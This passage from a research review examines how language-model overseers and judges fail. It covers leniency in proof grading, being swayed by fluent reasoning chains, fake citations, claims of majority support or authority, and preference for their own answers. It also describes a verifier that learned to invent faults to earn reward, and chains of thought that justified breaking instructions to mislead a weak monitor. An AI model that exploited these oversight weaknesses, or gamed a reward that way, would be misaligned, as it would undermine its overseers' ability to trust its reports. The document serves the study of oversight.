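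| Overseer | Flawed steps caught (%) | Sound steps flagged (%) | *d*′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 92.0 | 10.4 | 2.66 | 1.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7 | 29.6 | 2.15 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7 | 11.4 | 2.15 | 1.21 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught more of the flawed steps than any other model and GPT-4.1 caught the fewest, but their *d*′ is the same. If V3.1 raised its threshold until it flagged as few sound steps as GPT-4.1, it would catch about 83% of the flawed ones, almost the same as GPT-4.1. The two models differ in strictness but hardly in discrimination. o4-mini discriminates better than either, by a margin too large to attribute to chance.

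Mittal and Arike instead subtract the false-alarm rate from the detection rate. This puts V3.1 last, with 65 points against 71 for GPT-4.1 and 82 for o4-mini. Their measure describes performance at the thresholds the models used, but V3.1's strictness lowers its score. A developer may be able to correct strictness without retraining, as Zhou and colleagues did by adding a vector to a model's activations.

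o4-mini is reasoning-trained and GPT-4.1 is not, so the result fits the idea that reasoning training improves discrimination, although the two are not a matched pair. V3.1 adds little to the comparison. It can run with or without a thinking mode, and Mittal and Arike used default settings without reporting which mode was on.

All three models became much more critical when they had to read a whole solution and name the first step that didn't follow.

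| Overseer | Flawed solutions flagged (%) | Correct step named (%) | Sound solutions flagged (%) | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 94.2 | 68.0 | 40.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4 | 55.8 | 49.3 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 57.6 | 54.9 | 1.1 |

The length of the solutions probably explains much of this. A typical solution had 13 steps. An overseer with a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each sound step, independently, would flag about half of the sound solutions of that length. False alarms also make it harder to locate real errors, because an overseer that stops at an earlier, sound step never reaches the flawed one. All three models tended to name a step that came too early.

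The test itself may have caused some of the false alarms. The prompts that Mittal and Arike print contain the solution but not the problem, so a sound step that uses a fact from the problem could look unsupported. Under these prompts, the overseer must also judge whether each step follows from the previous ones, and a sound step that introduces a new variable or approach may not. ProcessBench overseers did see the problem, yet the reasoning-trained models still rejected more of the sound solutions to the hardest problems than an ordinary model did.

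### Missing steps

A model that is strict about written steps may still be charitable about missing ones. Mittal and Arike deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the steps from the middle of each sound solution and asked the same overseers to rate its completeness from 0 to 4. GPT-4.1 also produced reference ratings with access to the original solution and the deleted steps.

| Steps deleted | Reference | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
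|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.75 | 3.82 | 3.90 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.91 | 2.95 | 3.29 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 raised the most false alarms on single steps, but it was the most generous in this test. Its ratings also matched the reference least closely. With 70% of the middle steps removed, the rank correlation was 0.15, compared with 0.33 for each of the others. o4-mini was about as generous as GPT-4.1, so the test showed no sign that reasoning training makes an overseer more charitable about gaps.

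Some of this generosity was reasonable. The deletions were random, so some removed steps that any reader could supply. GPT-4.1 may also have rated solutions more harshly when it had access to the missing steps.

*Critical or Compliant?* tested omissions that were harder to excuse, because each removed a premise or inference that mattered to the conclusion. A model reasoned from an image and a short description of a social situation to a moral judgement. The researchers then removed a step, introduced a contradiction or added an invented detail. Each of 800 people recruited online read one chain of reasoning, either sound or altered, and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. They caught 39% of the omissions, 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details, and flagged 16% of the sound chains. Six models that can read images also caught a smaller share of the omissions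 (30–68%) than of the contradictions (70–94%).

Repeating the check did not help much. The researchers ran a model five times on each of 50 chains with an omission, and in 58% of these chains it never found the omission, although it caught contradictions every time.

A reader can't point to an omission in the text the way they can point to two statements that contradict each other. The researchers also suggest that people may accept an incomplete argument because the missing step seems too obvious to mention. Accepting such an argument can be fair, but it becomes charity when the reader never asks whether the unstated premise is true. Sun and colleagues' overseers also had trouble with missing steps in mathematics.

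Part of the problem may be that overseers do not count an omission as an error unless told to. The researchers gave a model three different prompts for the same task. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Prompt | Omissions caught (%) | Sound chains flagged (%) | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether there is a factual or logical error | 31 | 20 | 0.3 |
| Defines the three kinds of flaw | 79 | 20 | 1.6 |
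| Also asks it to look for a missing premise | 90 | 50 | 1.3 |

Defining the flaws made the model much better at telling flawed chains from sound ones. Also asking it to look for a missing premise mostly made it stricter. It caught a few more omissions but flagged half of the sound chains, and it caught fewer contradictions (82% instead of 98%). A developer who wants a less charitable overseer should therefore begin by defining what counts as a flaw, since a general push to be suspicious causes more false alarms.

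### Marking proofs

Mathematical proofs offer a practical test, because experts already mark them in competitions and university courses. Model graders have mostly been too lenient.

In early 2025, researchers didn't trust models to grade proofs. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competitions, called automated grading of proofs "currently insufficient" and used human experts. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), three models marked solutions to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) using a marking scheme and a correct solution. o4-mini's marks were closest to the experts'. o3-mini gave especially low marks to two solvers that often presented several solutions or laid out their work chaotically, so untidy presentation may have made it too harsh. *RefGrader* (2025) had models mark proofs from 0 to 7 and found that they tended to give too many points to proofs that deserved 3 or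 fewer, including incomplete outlines. The scale accounts for some of this, since a proof that deserves 0 can't be marked too low.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models. They planted errors in correct solutions to the six 2025 USAMO problems, producing 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs, and had two experts mark each one out of 7. The models ran with thinking on and could see a correct solution and the marking scheme.

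In the table, a positive average error means the model was too lenient. An agreement of 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, with large disagreements counting more than small ones. The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. The last two columns show results from a method that makes the model argue for different marks before settling on one.

| Overseer | One attempt: average error | One attempt: agreement | Arguing for each mark: average error | Arguing for each mark: agreement |
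|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.69 | 0.59 | −0.60 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | +1.35 | 0.45 | +0.34 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.73 | 0.33 | −0.98 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +2.24 | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.35 |

Three of the four reasoning-trained models were more than a point too lenient. The fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was harsh and agreed best with the experts. Taking the most common of 16 marks hardly changed the leniency, so it was not random noise. Kimi K2.5, for example, was still 2.15 points too generous.

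The marking scheme may explain part of the leniency. Ospanov and colleagues penalised errors in fundamental steps heavily, so one gap could lead to deductions in several parts of the scheme. A model that identified the gap but deducted points for it only once would look lenient, even though it had not missed or excused the error.

Arguing for each mark worked better than voting. The model writes a case for every mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rates how fair these cases are, with more ratings for the most promising and the least certain ones. The model therefore has to look for reasons to give a low mark, which may be why the method reduced leniency so much. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't be used on problems that nobody has solved.

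Without a reference solution or marking scheme, no model's agreement with the experts exceeded 0.53. In a smaller experiment, also without those aids and with thinking off, training brought Qwen3.5-27B's marks close to the right average, but the model still couldn't distinguish stronger proofs from weaker ones. Before training, it marked proofs 3.4 points too low on average, and its agreement with the correct marks was slightly worse than chance (−0.11). After the researchers trained it on artificial examples, its average error was 0.2 points, but its agreement was still close to chance (0.06).

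In a larger study of university mathematics by Gonzalez and colleagues, 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours marking more than 1,300 proofs by five models, in subjects from graph theory to complex analysis. They passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table compares three of the seven model judges. The *d*′ values, and the false-alarm rates for Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.2 Pro, are calculated from the published figures.

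| Overseer | All proofs passed (%) | Flawed proofs passed (%) | Sound proofs failed (%) | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2 | 74.8 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2 | 39.6 | 12.3 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1 | 38.0 | 8.7 | 1.7 |

Llama 4 Maverick is only slightly worse than DeepSeek-V3 at telling sound proofs from flawed ones. Its main fault is leniency. It failed very few sound proofs but passed three-quarters of the flawed ones, which makes it look far worse than DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5.2 Pro, the only reasoning-trained model of the three, is somewhat better at telling them apart, but it still passed 38% of the flawed proofs.

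Random mistakes can't explain why all three passed more proofs than the experts did. About two-thirds of the proofs were sound, so a grader that made mistakes at random would wrongly fail more proofs than it wrongly passed, and its overall pass rate would drop.

The direction of the error varied by subject. In combinatorics, several judges gave marks that were much too high. Llama 4 Maverick's were 0.36 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and xAI's Grok 4 marked about 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept unstated steps in standard complex analysis calculations, while the models penalise them. If so, the models are over-critical of gaps that a specialist can fairly fill.

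However, random mistakes could produce the same contrast between subjects. The solvers did very well in complex analysis and badly in combinatorics. A grader's mistakes can only make the score of a perfect proof too low and that of a worthless proof too high, so an inaccurate grader would look harsh in complex analysis and lenient in combinatorics even if it applied the same standard to both.

Changing the written standard had little effect. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second rubric, suited to an undergraduate course, that penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them. The correlation between its marks and the experts' was 0.69 with the specialist rubric and 0.67 with the course rubric. They conclude that the model mostly applies its own standard of rigour. Prompts had a large effect in *Critical or Compliant?*, but those prompts named a kind of flaw that the model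 might not otherwise have looked for, whereas the course rubric asked GPT-5.2 Pro to apply a different standard to steps it was already checking.

Human marks are not a perfect reference either. Judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of model-written proofs, marked their verdict as uncertain for fewer than 3% of proofs, but confident judges can still disagree. Ospanov and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 90% among human judges who only have to pass or fail a proof.

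### Invented faults

Over-criticism can also go unnoticed in an overseer's grade, because the overseer may rightly reject a flawed proof but cite an error that doesn't exist. Training on verdicts alone can reward such false criticism.

Shao and colleagues ran into the problem when they trained a verifier, an overseer that lists a proof's faults and gives the proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier earned a reward of 1 − |its score − the expert's score| if it used the required format. The reward did not depend on whether the faults it listed were real.

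To solve this, the researchers used expert ratings of some of the verifier's reports to train a second checker, a model that judges whether each reported fault exists and whether the faults justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by this checker's rating, which is also 0, 0.5 or 1. The table shows the reward for a proof that the expert scored 0.5, assuming that the second checker makes no mistakes.

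| The verifier's report | Its score | Reward without second checker | Reward with second checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only real faults | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Real and invented faults | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only invented faults | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| No faults | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without the second checker, a verifier that can't find the fault does best by inventing one, but the second checker makes it better off admitting that it found nothing. After training with the second checker, the average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate. The second checker supplied both the training signal and these ratings, so some of the improvement may come from the verifier learning to write reports that this particular checker rates highly.

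The second checker does not penalize the verifier for missing errors. It is instructed to treat a report of no errors as reasonable even if the proof contains obvious ones, so only the score part of the reward discourages the verifier from passing bad proofs.

Shao and colleagues run the verifier many times on the same proof to catch more faults, and have the second checker review every fault it reports. Suppose one attempt finds the real fault in a flawed proof 30% of the time and invents a fault in a sound proof 10% of the time. Eight independent attempts would find the real fault at least once in 94% of flawed proofs, but would also invent at least one in 57% of sound proofs. If the second checker confirms nine in ten real faults and rejects nine in ten invented ones, these figures become 92% and 8%. The overseer can then be strict at first without raising so many false alarms.

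This procedure completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. But the benefit depends on the attempts failing independently. If a model overlooks the same gap every time, as happened with most of the omissions in *Critical or Compliant?*, the second checker has no reported fault to review.

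## Being persuaded by reasoning that sounds right

An overseer can accept a flawed argument because it reads well. People can make the same mistake outside their own field, where they can't check the claims and rely on signs such as confidence and detail. A chain of thought gives an overseer more evidence, since it may show a mistake, but it may also make a wrong answer look right. Researchers can test which effect is stronger by having the same overseer judge the same answers with and without the chain.

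### The same answers with and without the chain

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested ten judges on four sets of questions. Natural Questions asks for single facts, HotpotQA requires combining several facts, and GSM8K and MATH-500 contain mathematics problems. Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning chains. The judge had to reply with only "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not.

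The judges include a matched pair, the ordinary GLM4-32B and the reasoning-trained GLM4-Z1-32B. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions, only 23.2% of which were right. Tu and colleagues report errors as shares of all answers, so the percentages here are recalculated to give false acceptances as a share of wrong answers and false alarms as a share of right answers. The *d*′ values, which measure discrimination, come from the same figures.

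| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, no chain (%) | Wrong answers accepted, with chain (%) | Right answers rejected, no chain (%) | Right answers rejected, with chain (%) | *d*′, no chain | *d*′, with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-32B | 61 | 83 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| GLM4-Z1-32B | 19 | 57 | 25 | 15 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 29 | 11 | 17 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 | 23 | 9 | 25 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
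| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 8 | 9 | 44 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The reasoning-trained GLM model accepted fewer wrong answers than its ordinary counterpart in both conditions, but the chain raised its false acceptance rate more, by 38 percentage points compared with 22. The pattern was similar for Qwen3-14B's answers, where the reasoning-trained model's rate rose from 22% to 66% and the ordinary model's from 75% to 92%.

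When neither model saw the chain, the reasoning-trained model did better because it was stricter. It rejected many more wrong answers, but also many more right ones, and its *d*′ was the same as the ordinary model's. Seeing the chain made it more lenient and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chain also made the judge worse at telling them apart with Qwen3-14B's answers, but hardly at all with Qwen3-32B's, where it mainly made the judge more lenient. The ordinary model's *d*′ with the chain is imprecise because the model rejected only one of the 116 right answers.

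Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can sometimes use the chain as evidence, citing DeepSeek-V3.1, whose verdicts were correct 63.4% of the time without the chain and 76.2% with it. But more than three-quarters of the answers were wrong, so a judge could improve its score by rejecting more of them. DeepSeek-V3.1 did become much stricter with the chain. All ten judges, including DeepSeek-V3.1, had a lower *d*′ with the chain, although some of the drops are small enough to be due to chance.

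These judges had to give a verdict without reasoning first, which is a serious limitation for a study of reasoning-trained models. GLM4-Z1-32B normally works through a question before answering, and might have detected more errors if it had done so here. Its many false alarms may also have come from caution, because a judge that can't check an answer may reasonably report uncertainty.

The chain was more useful on GSM8K, where it gave the judges working that they could not write themselves. GLM4-Z1-32B rejected 57% of Qwen3-8B's right answers without the chain and 13% with it. But 94% of the answers were right, so a judge could do well on this set mostly by being lenient. Tu and colleagues also built a balanced set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers from MATH-500. On that set, Qwen3-8B accepted 53% of the wrong answers without the chain and 84% with it. For GPT-4o, the share rose only from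 1% to 9%.

### More convincing authors

On Natural Questions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more lenient when they saw DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning chains, but not when they saw Qwen3-8B's. GPT-4o accepted 17% of wrong answers without DeepSeek-V3.1's chains and 87% with them, while Claude's acceptance rate rose from 12% to 63%. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's chains look plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong. A more capable model's errors seem harder to catch here, as they do in mathematics.

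A stronger judge may still be harder to fool when a weak model wrote the reasoning. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) found that chains of thought in which a small model justified breaking its instructions misled a small monitor but rarely misled a stronger one.

Some of the answers that Tu and colleagues count as wrong are debatable. For a question about when Toyota first came to the United States, the reference answer is 1957, but Qwen3-8B answered 1958. According to its chain, Toyota sold its first car there in 1958, though some sources give 1957 for the first import. The question doesn't specify which event it means, so a judge that reads this chain has a fair reason to accept the answer. Cases like this would make chains look more misleading than they are.

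When Qwen3-8B had to name the woman in the music video for Green Day's "21 Guns", it first placed the song on the wrong album. It then produced a consistent story about a fan who took part in the video, and gave the wrong name. Tu and colleagues think chains of reasoning like this mislead weak judges because each statement fits the ones before it, even though the starting point is false.

### Disrupting the chain

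To find out what makes a chain convincing, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into Qwen3-8B's chains, including one that said the Earth orbits the Sun every 365 days. In other versions, they made some of these sentences false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. The answers stayed the same, and 44.8% of them were right. The table shows the share of all answers that each judge accepted.

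| Judge | Original chain (%) | True sentences at the start (%) | True sentences at the end (%) | One false sentence, at the start (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0 | 61.0 | 86.0 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4o | 48.6 | 18.4 | 39.2 | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.4 | 95.0 |

Tu and colleagues infer that both fluency and factual accuracy affect the judges. Adding the irrelevant sentences had a larger effect than making them false. When they came at the start, they lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate by 30 points, and making one false lowered it by another five. Adding more false sentences did not consistently lower acceptance.

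The lower acceptance rates do not mean that the judges assessed the answers better. A true statement about the Earth's orbit is no evidence against an answer about a music video, yet DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected nearly every answer, including almost all the right ones. The experiment also changes more than fluency, because each added sentence reads smoothly but makes the chain as a whole less relevant. A judge might reasonably suspect from an abrupt digression that the author's reasoning has gone wrong.

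### Majorities, experts and pauses for thought

A judge can also be swayed by a claim about who supports an answer. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on some of the first widely available reasoning-trained models. The judges include two matched pairs, DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3-70B with a version distilled from R1. They chose the better response in four sets of preference pairs and the correct answer to ten-option exam questions in four subjects. The researchers then added a statement that most people favoured a wrong answer, or that an authority supported it.

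The table shows the two combinations in which these statements lowered accuracy the most. Each figure is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over four sets of questions.

| Added statement | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3-70B | R1-distilled Llama | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority support, preference pairs | −32.5 | −20.5 | −36.5 | −27.8 | −7.3 |
| Authority, exam questions | −22.0 | −11.3 | −13.8 | −19.8 | −6.5 |

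Wang and colleagues write that reasoning-trained models are no more robust to majority opinion than ordinary ones on the preference pairs, but in their own figures the reasoning-trained model lost less accuracy in both matched pairs. The results for authority are mixed. R1 lost about half as much accuracy as V3, while the distilled Llama lost more than the original. GPT-4o, an ordinary model, was the least affected in both tests, so a model can resist such statements without reasoning training. In the other two combinations, accuracy changed by about three points or less on average in both matched pairs.

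Small differences in these results mean little, because the distilled Llama's accuracy in mathematics before any statement was added was 37% in the majority experiment and 57% in the authority experiment. The exam questions also test oversight only indirectly, since choosing among ten options is closer to solving a problem than to checking someone's reasoning.

Irrelevant remarks, such as "Answer A will go hiking this weekend", lowered the accuracy of the ordinary models more than that of the reasoning-trained models. On one set of preference pairs, attaching such a remark to the better response lowered V3's accuracy from 70% to 40% and R1's from 68% to 56%. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell from 80% to 60% and the distilled model's from 78% to 74%.

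The judges' chains of thought suggest how they come to defer to others. In a chemistry question that Wang and colleagues examined, R1 first reached the right answer, then lost confidence when it considered the supposed authority and switched to the wrong one. In the case studies in *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026), a model likewise reasons correctly, meets an appeal to authority, writes something like "Maybe I'm misremembering" and defers. The paper attributes this to models learning from their original training text that experts and majorities are often right.

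Wang and colleagues also found that some judges favoured whichever response came last. They suspected that the judges treated the first response as a draft and the second as a considered conclusion. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two responses, which strengthened the preference for the later one. They call this superficial reflection bias and link it to training on text in which long reasoning precedes the answer.

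Reasoning training is an unlikely cause, however, because V3 reacted similarly to the phrase and had a stronger preference for the last response to begin with. Averaged over the four sets of preference pairs, V3 was right 89% of the time when the better response came second and 55% when it came first, compared with 81% and 70% for R1. Wang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek models share the tendency because they share training data.

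### Newer judges

In 2026, several groups repeated such tests on more models. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 biases. It uses pairs of responses that people have ranked. For style biases, such as favoring assertive wording, another model rewrites both responses so that only the worse one has the favored style. The score is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong, so lower is better.

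| Judge | Reasoning-trained | Assertive wording | Citations | Majority support | "Wait" phrase | Order | All 12 biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 11.6 | 10.6 | 15.1 | 11.4 | 7.9 | 11.8 |
| o4-mini | yes | 10.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 12.3 |
| Kimi K2 | no | 9.0 | 5.8 | 22.6 | 8.7 | 25.4 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | 23.3 | 20.9 | 31.0 | 33.7 | 30.0 | 26.9 |

The researchers conclude that strong reasoning ability helps judges resist these biases. But Kimi K2, an ordinary model, did about as well overall as the reasoning-trained R1 and o4-mini, and the ordinary judges that did much worse were older or much smaller. The study didn't compare any models that differed only in reasoning training. Kimi K2 was more sensitive than R1 and o4-mini to the order of the responses and to majority support, so reasoning training may help with those two biases in particular.

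Some of the changed verdicts on JudgeBiasBench are probably random, because a judge may give different verdicts on the same prompt. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) measured this in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* by sending each original prompt twice. On one of their two sets of questions, judges from 2026 changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts. The effect of the "wait" phrase on R1, o4-mini and Kimi K2 could therefore be small, although chance can't explain the result for Qwen2.5-7B.

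Lukassen and colleagues subtracted these random changes and counted a bias only if they could be confident that it affected more than 5 verdicts in 100. Their judges included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and each wrote a short explanation before its verdict. Swapping the order of the responses changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for the five judges from 2026, compared with 21 for GPT-4o and 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Neither the order nor a claim that most people preferred the worse response met the threshold for a bias in any of the five.

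Rewriting a response to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful affected the 2026 judges about as much as the 2024 ones. However, some rewrites misled almost every judge and others almost none, so the misleading ones may have changed more than the tone. The better response in each pair was also the clearer one, and an emotional rewrite could have made it less clear.

The newer judges also tended to decide against a response that contained an invented citation, which caused mistakes when that response was the better one. Whether this is a bias is debatable, because an invented citation is a real fault. Lukassen and colleagues note that only a test with genuine citations could settle the question.

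Fabricated sources can still persuade judges in other settings. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) took factual questions that invite common misconceptions and had a model add fake research and scholarly jargon to the wrong answers, while leaving the right ones plain. In another version, the wrong answers sounded certain and the right ones hesitant. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer.

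| Judge | Fake authority (%) | Fake authority, after a warning (%) | Fake authority, after self-critique (%) | Assertive wording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 99.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 92.8 |

A lack of knowledge can't be the main reason for the low scores on fake authority, because the judges did much better on assertive wording with questions from the same source. The contrast with Lukassen and colleagues' result may come from the choice of judges or from how convincing the fake authority was. Some citations in their test were implausible, whereas Yin and colleagues had a model work the false authority into the answer itself.

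Warning the judge about fake authority beforehand worked better than asking it to review its verdict for bias afterwards. The warning corrected 62 of Claude Opus 4.6's 106 mistakes, and the review corrected 28. In a typical failed review, which closely resembles rationalization, the model identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false but kept its verdict, judging it unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

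These tests show that newer judges resist some kinds of persuasion better, but they don't show that reasoning training is the cause. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts in four model families on 30 tests for human cognitive biases. The reasoning models were not less biased in any family. Their bias was 0.031 higher on average across the families, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.074, so the study found no reliable difference.

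Writing something before the verdict may matter more. In Jayarao and colleagues' test, a small model was more consistent with thinking turned on. Lukassen and colleagues also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. When a prompt claimed that a majority supported the worse response, Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance, while two decision models built on it changed 26 and 27. The decision models may have changed more verdicts because they wrote no explanation, but they also had further training, which could have had the same effect.

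### A taste for reasoning models' prose

A model's writing style can sway judges even when they see no chain of thought and the task has no right answer. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared short stories by reasoning-trained and ordinary models from the same developers. Seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of stories without knowing which model had written them. Language models also rated each story from 1 to 5 on qualities such as authenticity and empathy, and the story in each pair with the higher average counted as the judging models' choice.

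| Stories compared | Readers' votes for the reasoning model (%) | Pairs in which the judges chose the reasoning model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-4o, GPT-5 choosing how long to think | 60.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-4o, GPT-5 on high effort | 62.9 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9 | 95.0 |
| All pairs | 55.2 | 98.3 |

Most of the judges were older Llama models without reasoning training, so these results are about how reasoning-trained models write, not how they judge. They matter for oversight because a developer relying on such judges could conclude that reasoning training had improved a model's stories even though readers saw no clear improvement.

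The gap between 55.2% and 98.3% makes the disagreement look larger than it is. The readers hardly agreed with each other, which pulls their combined vote towards 50%, while even a slight preference in the judges' scores counts as a win. R1's average lead over V3 was only about 0.2 points on the five-point scale. Still, the judges chose R1's story in 19 of 20 pairs, while the readers slightly preferred V3's.

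The judges gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences were 6.5 words shorter on average than GPT-4o's. But R1 and V3 wrote sentences of similar length, so the judges must have been responding to something else in R1's stories as well.

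## Preferring one's own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above others'. A judge that gives higher ratings to a certain kind of writing will often write that way itself. Self-preference matters for oversight because developers often use the same model to write answers and grade them.

A judge sometimes favours its own answer because that answer is better. To identify such cases, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used problems with checkable answers in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* Self-preference is legitimate when the judge's answer is right and the other is wrong, and harmful when the reverse is true.

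### Usually right, but stubborn when wrong

To measure the harmful kind, let *n<sub>k</sub>* be the number of problems that opponent *k* solved and the judge got wrong. On *h<sub>k</sub>* of these, the judge still preferred its own answer. With *M* opponents, the harmful rate is

*H* = (1/*M*) × (*h*<sub>1</sub>/*n*<sub>1</sub> + … + *h<sub>M</sub>*/*n<sub>M</sub>*).

Suppose the judge solves 45 problems that a weak opponent gets wrong, and the opponent solves 5 that the judge gets wrong. The judge picks its own answer on 44 of the 45 and on 4 of the 5. Of its 48 votes for itself, 44 (92%) are legitimate, but its harmful rate is 80%, because it picks its own answer on 4 of the 5 problems it got wrong. Now suppose a stronger opponent solves 20 problems that the judge gets wrong, and the judge picks its own answer on 4 of them, a harmful rate of 20%. The judge's harmful rate over both opponents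 is then 50%, because the two rates are averaged equally, regardless of how many problems each is based on.

Chen and colleagues had 11 ordinary models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compare their own answers with those of the same seven opponents, ranging from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The problems came from MATH500 (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and MBPP+ (short Python programs). Judges saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. If a judge picked a different winner when the order changed, that also counted as a tie.

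Models that were better at solving problems were also better judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across the three tests. They voted for their own answers more often, and those votes were mostly correct. When only one of the two answers to a MATH500 problem was right, 97.3% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were correct, compared with 51.8% for Llama-3.2-3B. But when its own answer was the wrong one, Qwen2.5-72B still voted for itself 86.2% of the time, the highest rate of any model. In those cases, it always chose its own answer over those of five of the seven opponents, and chose the answers of GPT-4o and Mistral-Small about half the time.

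Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models show a stronger preference for their own answers when those answers are wrong. On MATH500, this pattern is clear only for some model families. The rate of harmful self-preference in the Qwen models rose from 57.5% at 3 billion parameters to 86.2% at 72 billion, while the Llama models all stayed between 29% and 40%. On MMLU, the larger models in both families had much higher rates than the smallest ones.

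A high harmful rate can also arise without favouritism. A judge that solves the problem again and picks the matching answer will choose its own wrong answer whenever it repeats its mistake, but it would choose that answer whoever had written it. Choosing its own answer can even be a sensible strategy. In the example above, a judge that always chose its own answer over the weak opponent's would be right 45 times out of 50, with a harmful rate of 100%.

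### Reasoning before the verdict

Chen and colleagues then had five of the ordinary models reason before giving a verdict, and compared them with five models of the same sizes distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the average harmful rate for each group of five, calculated from the detailed results.

| Test | Ordinary, no reasoning (%) | Ordinary, prompted to reason (%) | R1-distilled (%) |
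|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50.2 | 29.3 | 21.7 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 54.1 | 48.8 |
| MBPP+ | 52.2 | 32.0 | 11.1 |

Prompted reasoning lowered the rate for every model on every test, and the distilled judges always had the lowest rate. The test of prompting is better controlled, because the same model judged the same answers and only the text before the verdict changed.

The distilled judges differed from the ordinary ones in more than their training. They wrote about three to six times as much as the prompted models before giving a verdict. They also judged different answers, because a distilled judge's "own" answer is the one it wrote itself, with the chain of thought removed.

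This may have given the distilled judges mistakes that were easier to recognise, especially in the Python programs. The 32-billion-parameter distilled judge had a harmful rate of 1.6% against GPT-4o, which is possible only if it failed at least 61 tasks that GPT-4o got right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with ordinary models, and its data included only 56 wrong programs from the Qwen model of that size. If the distilled model's extra failures were obvious ones, such as incomplete code, its low harmful rate would be weak evidence that it is impartial.

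### Comparing with other models' mistakes

Roytburg and colleagues asked whether judges favour themselves or simply judge badly on problems they can't solve. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem, and kept the right answer beside it. The effect of authorship is then a surplus:

surplus = probability of voting for its own wrong answer − probability of voting for another model's wrong answer.

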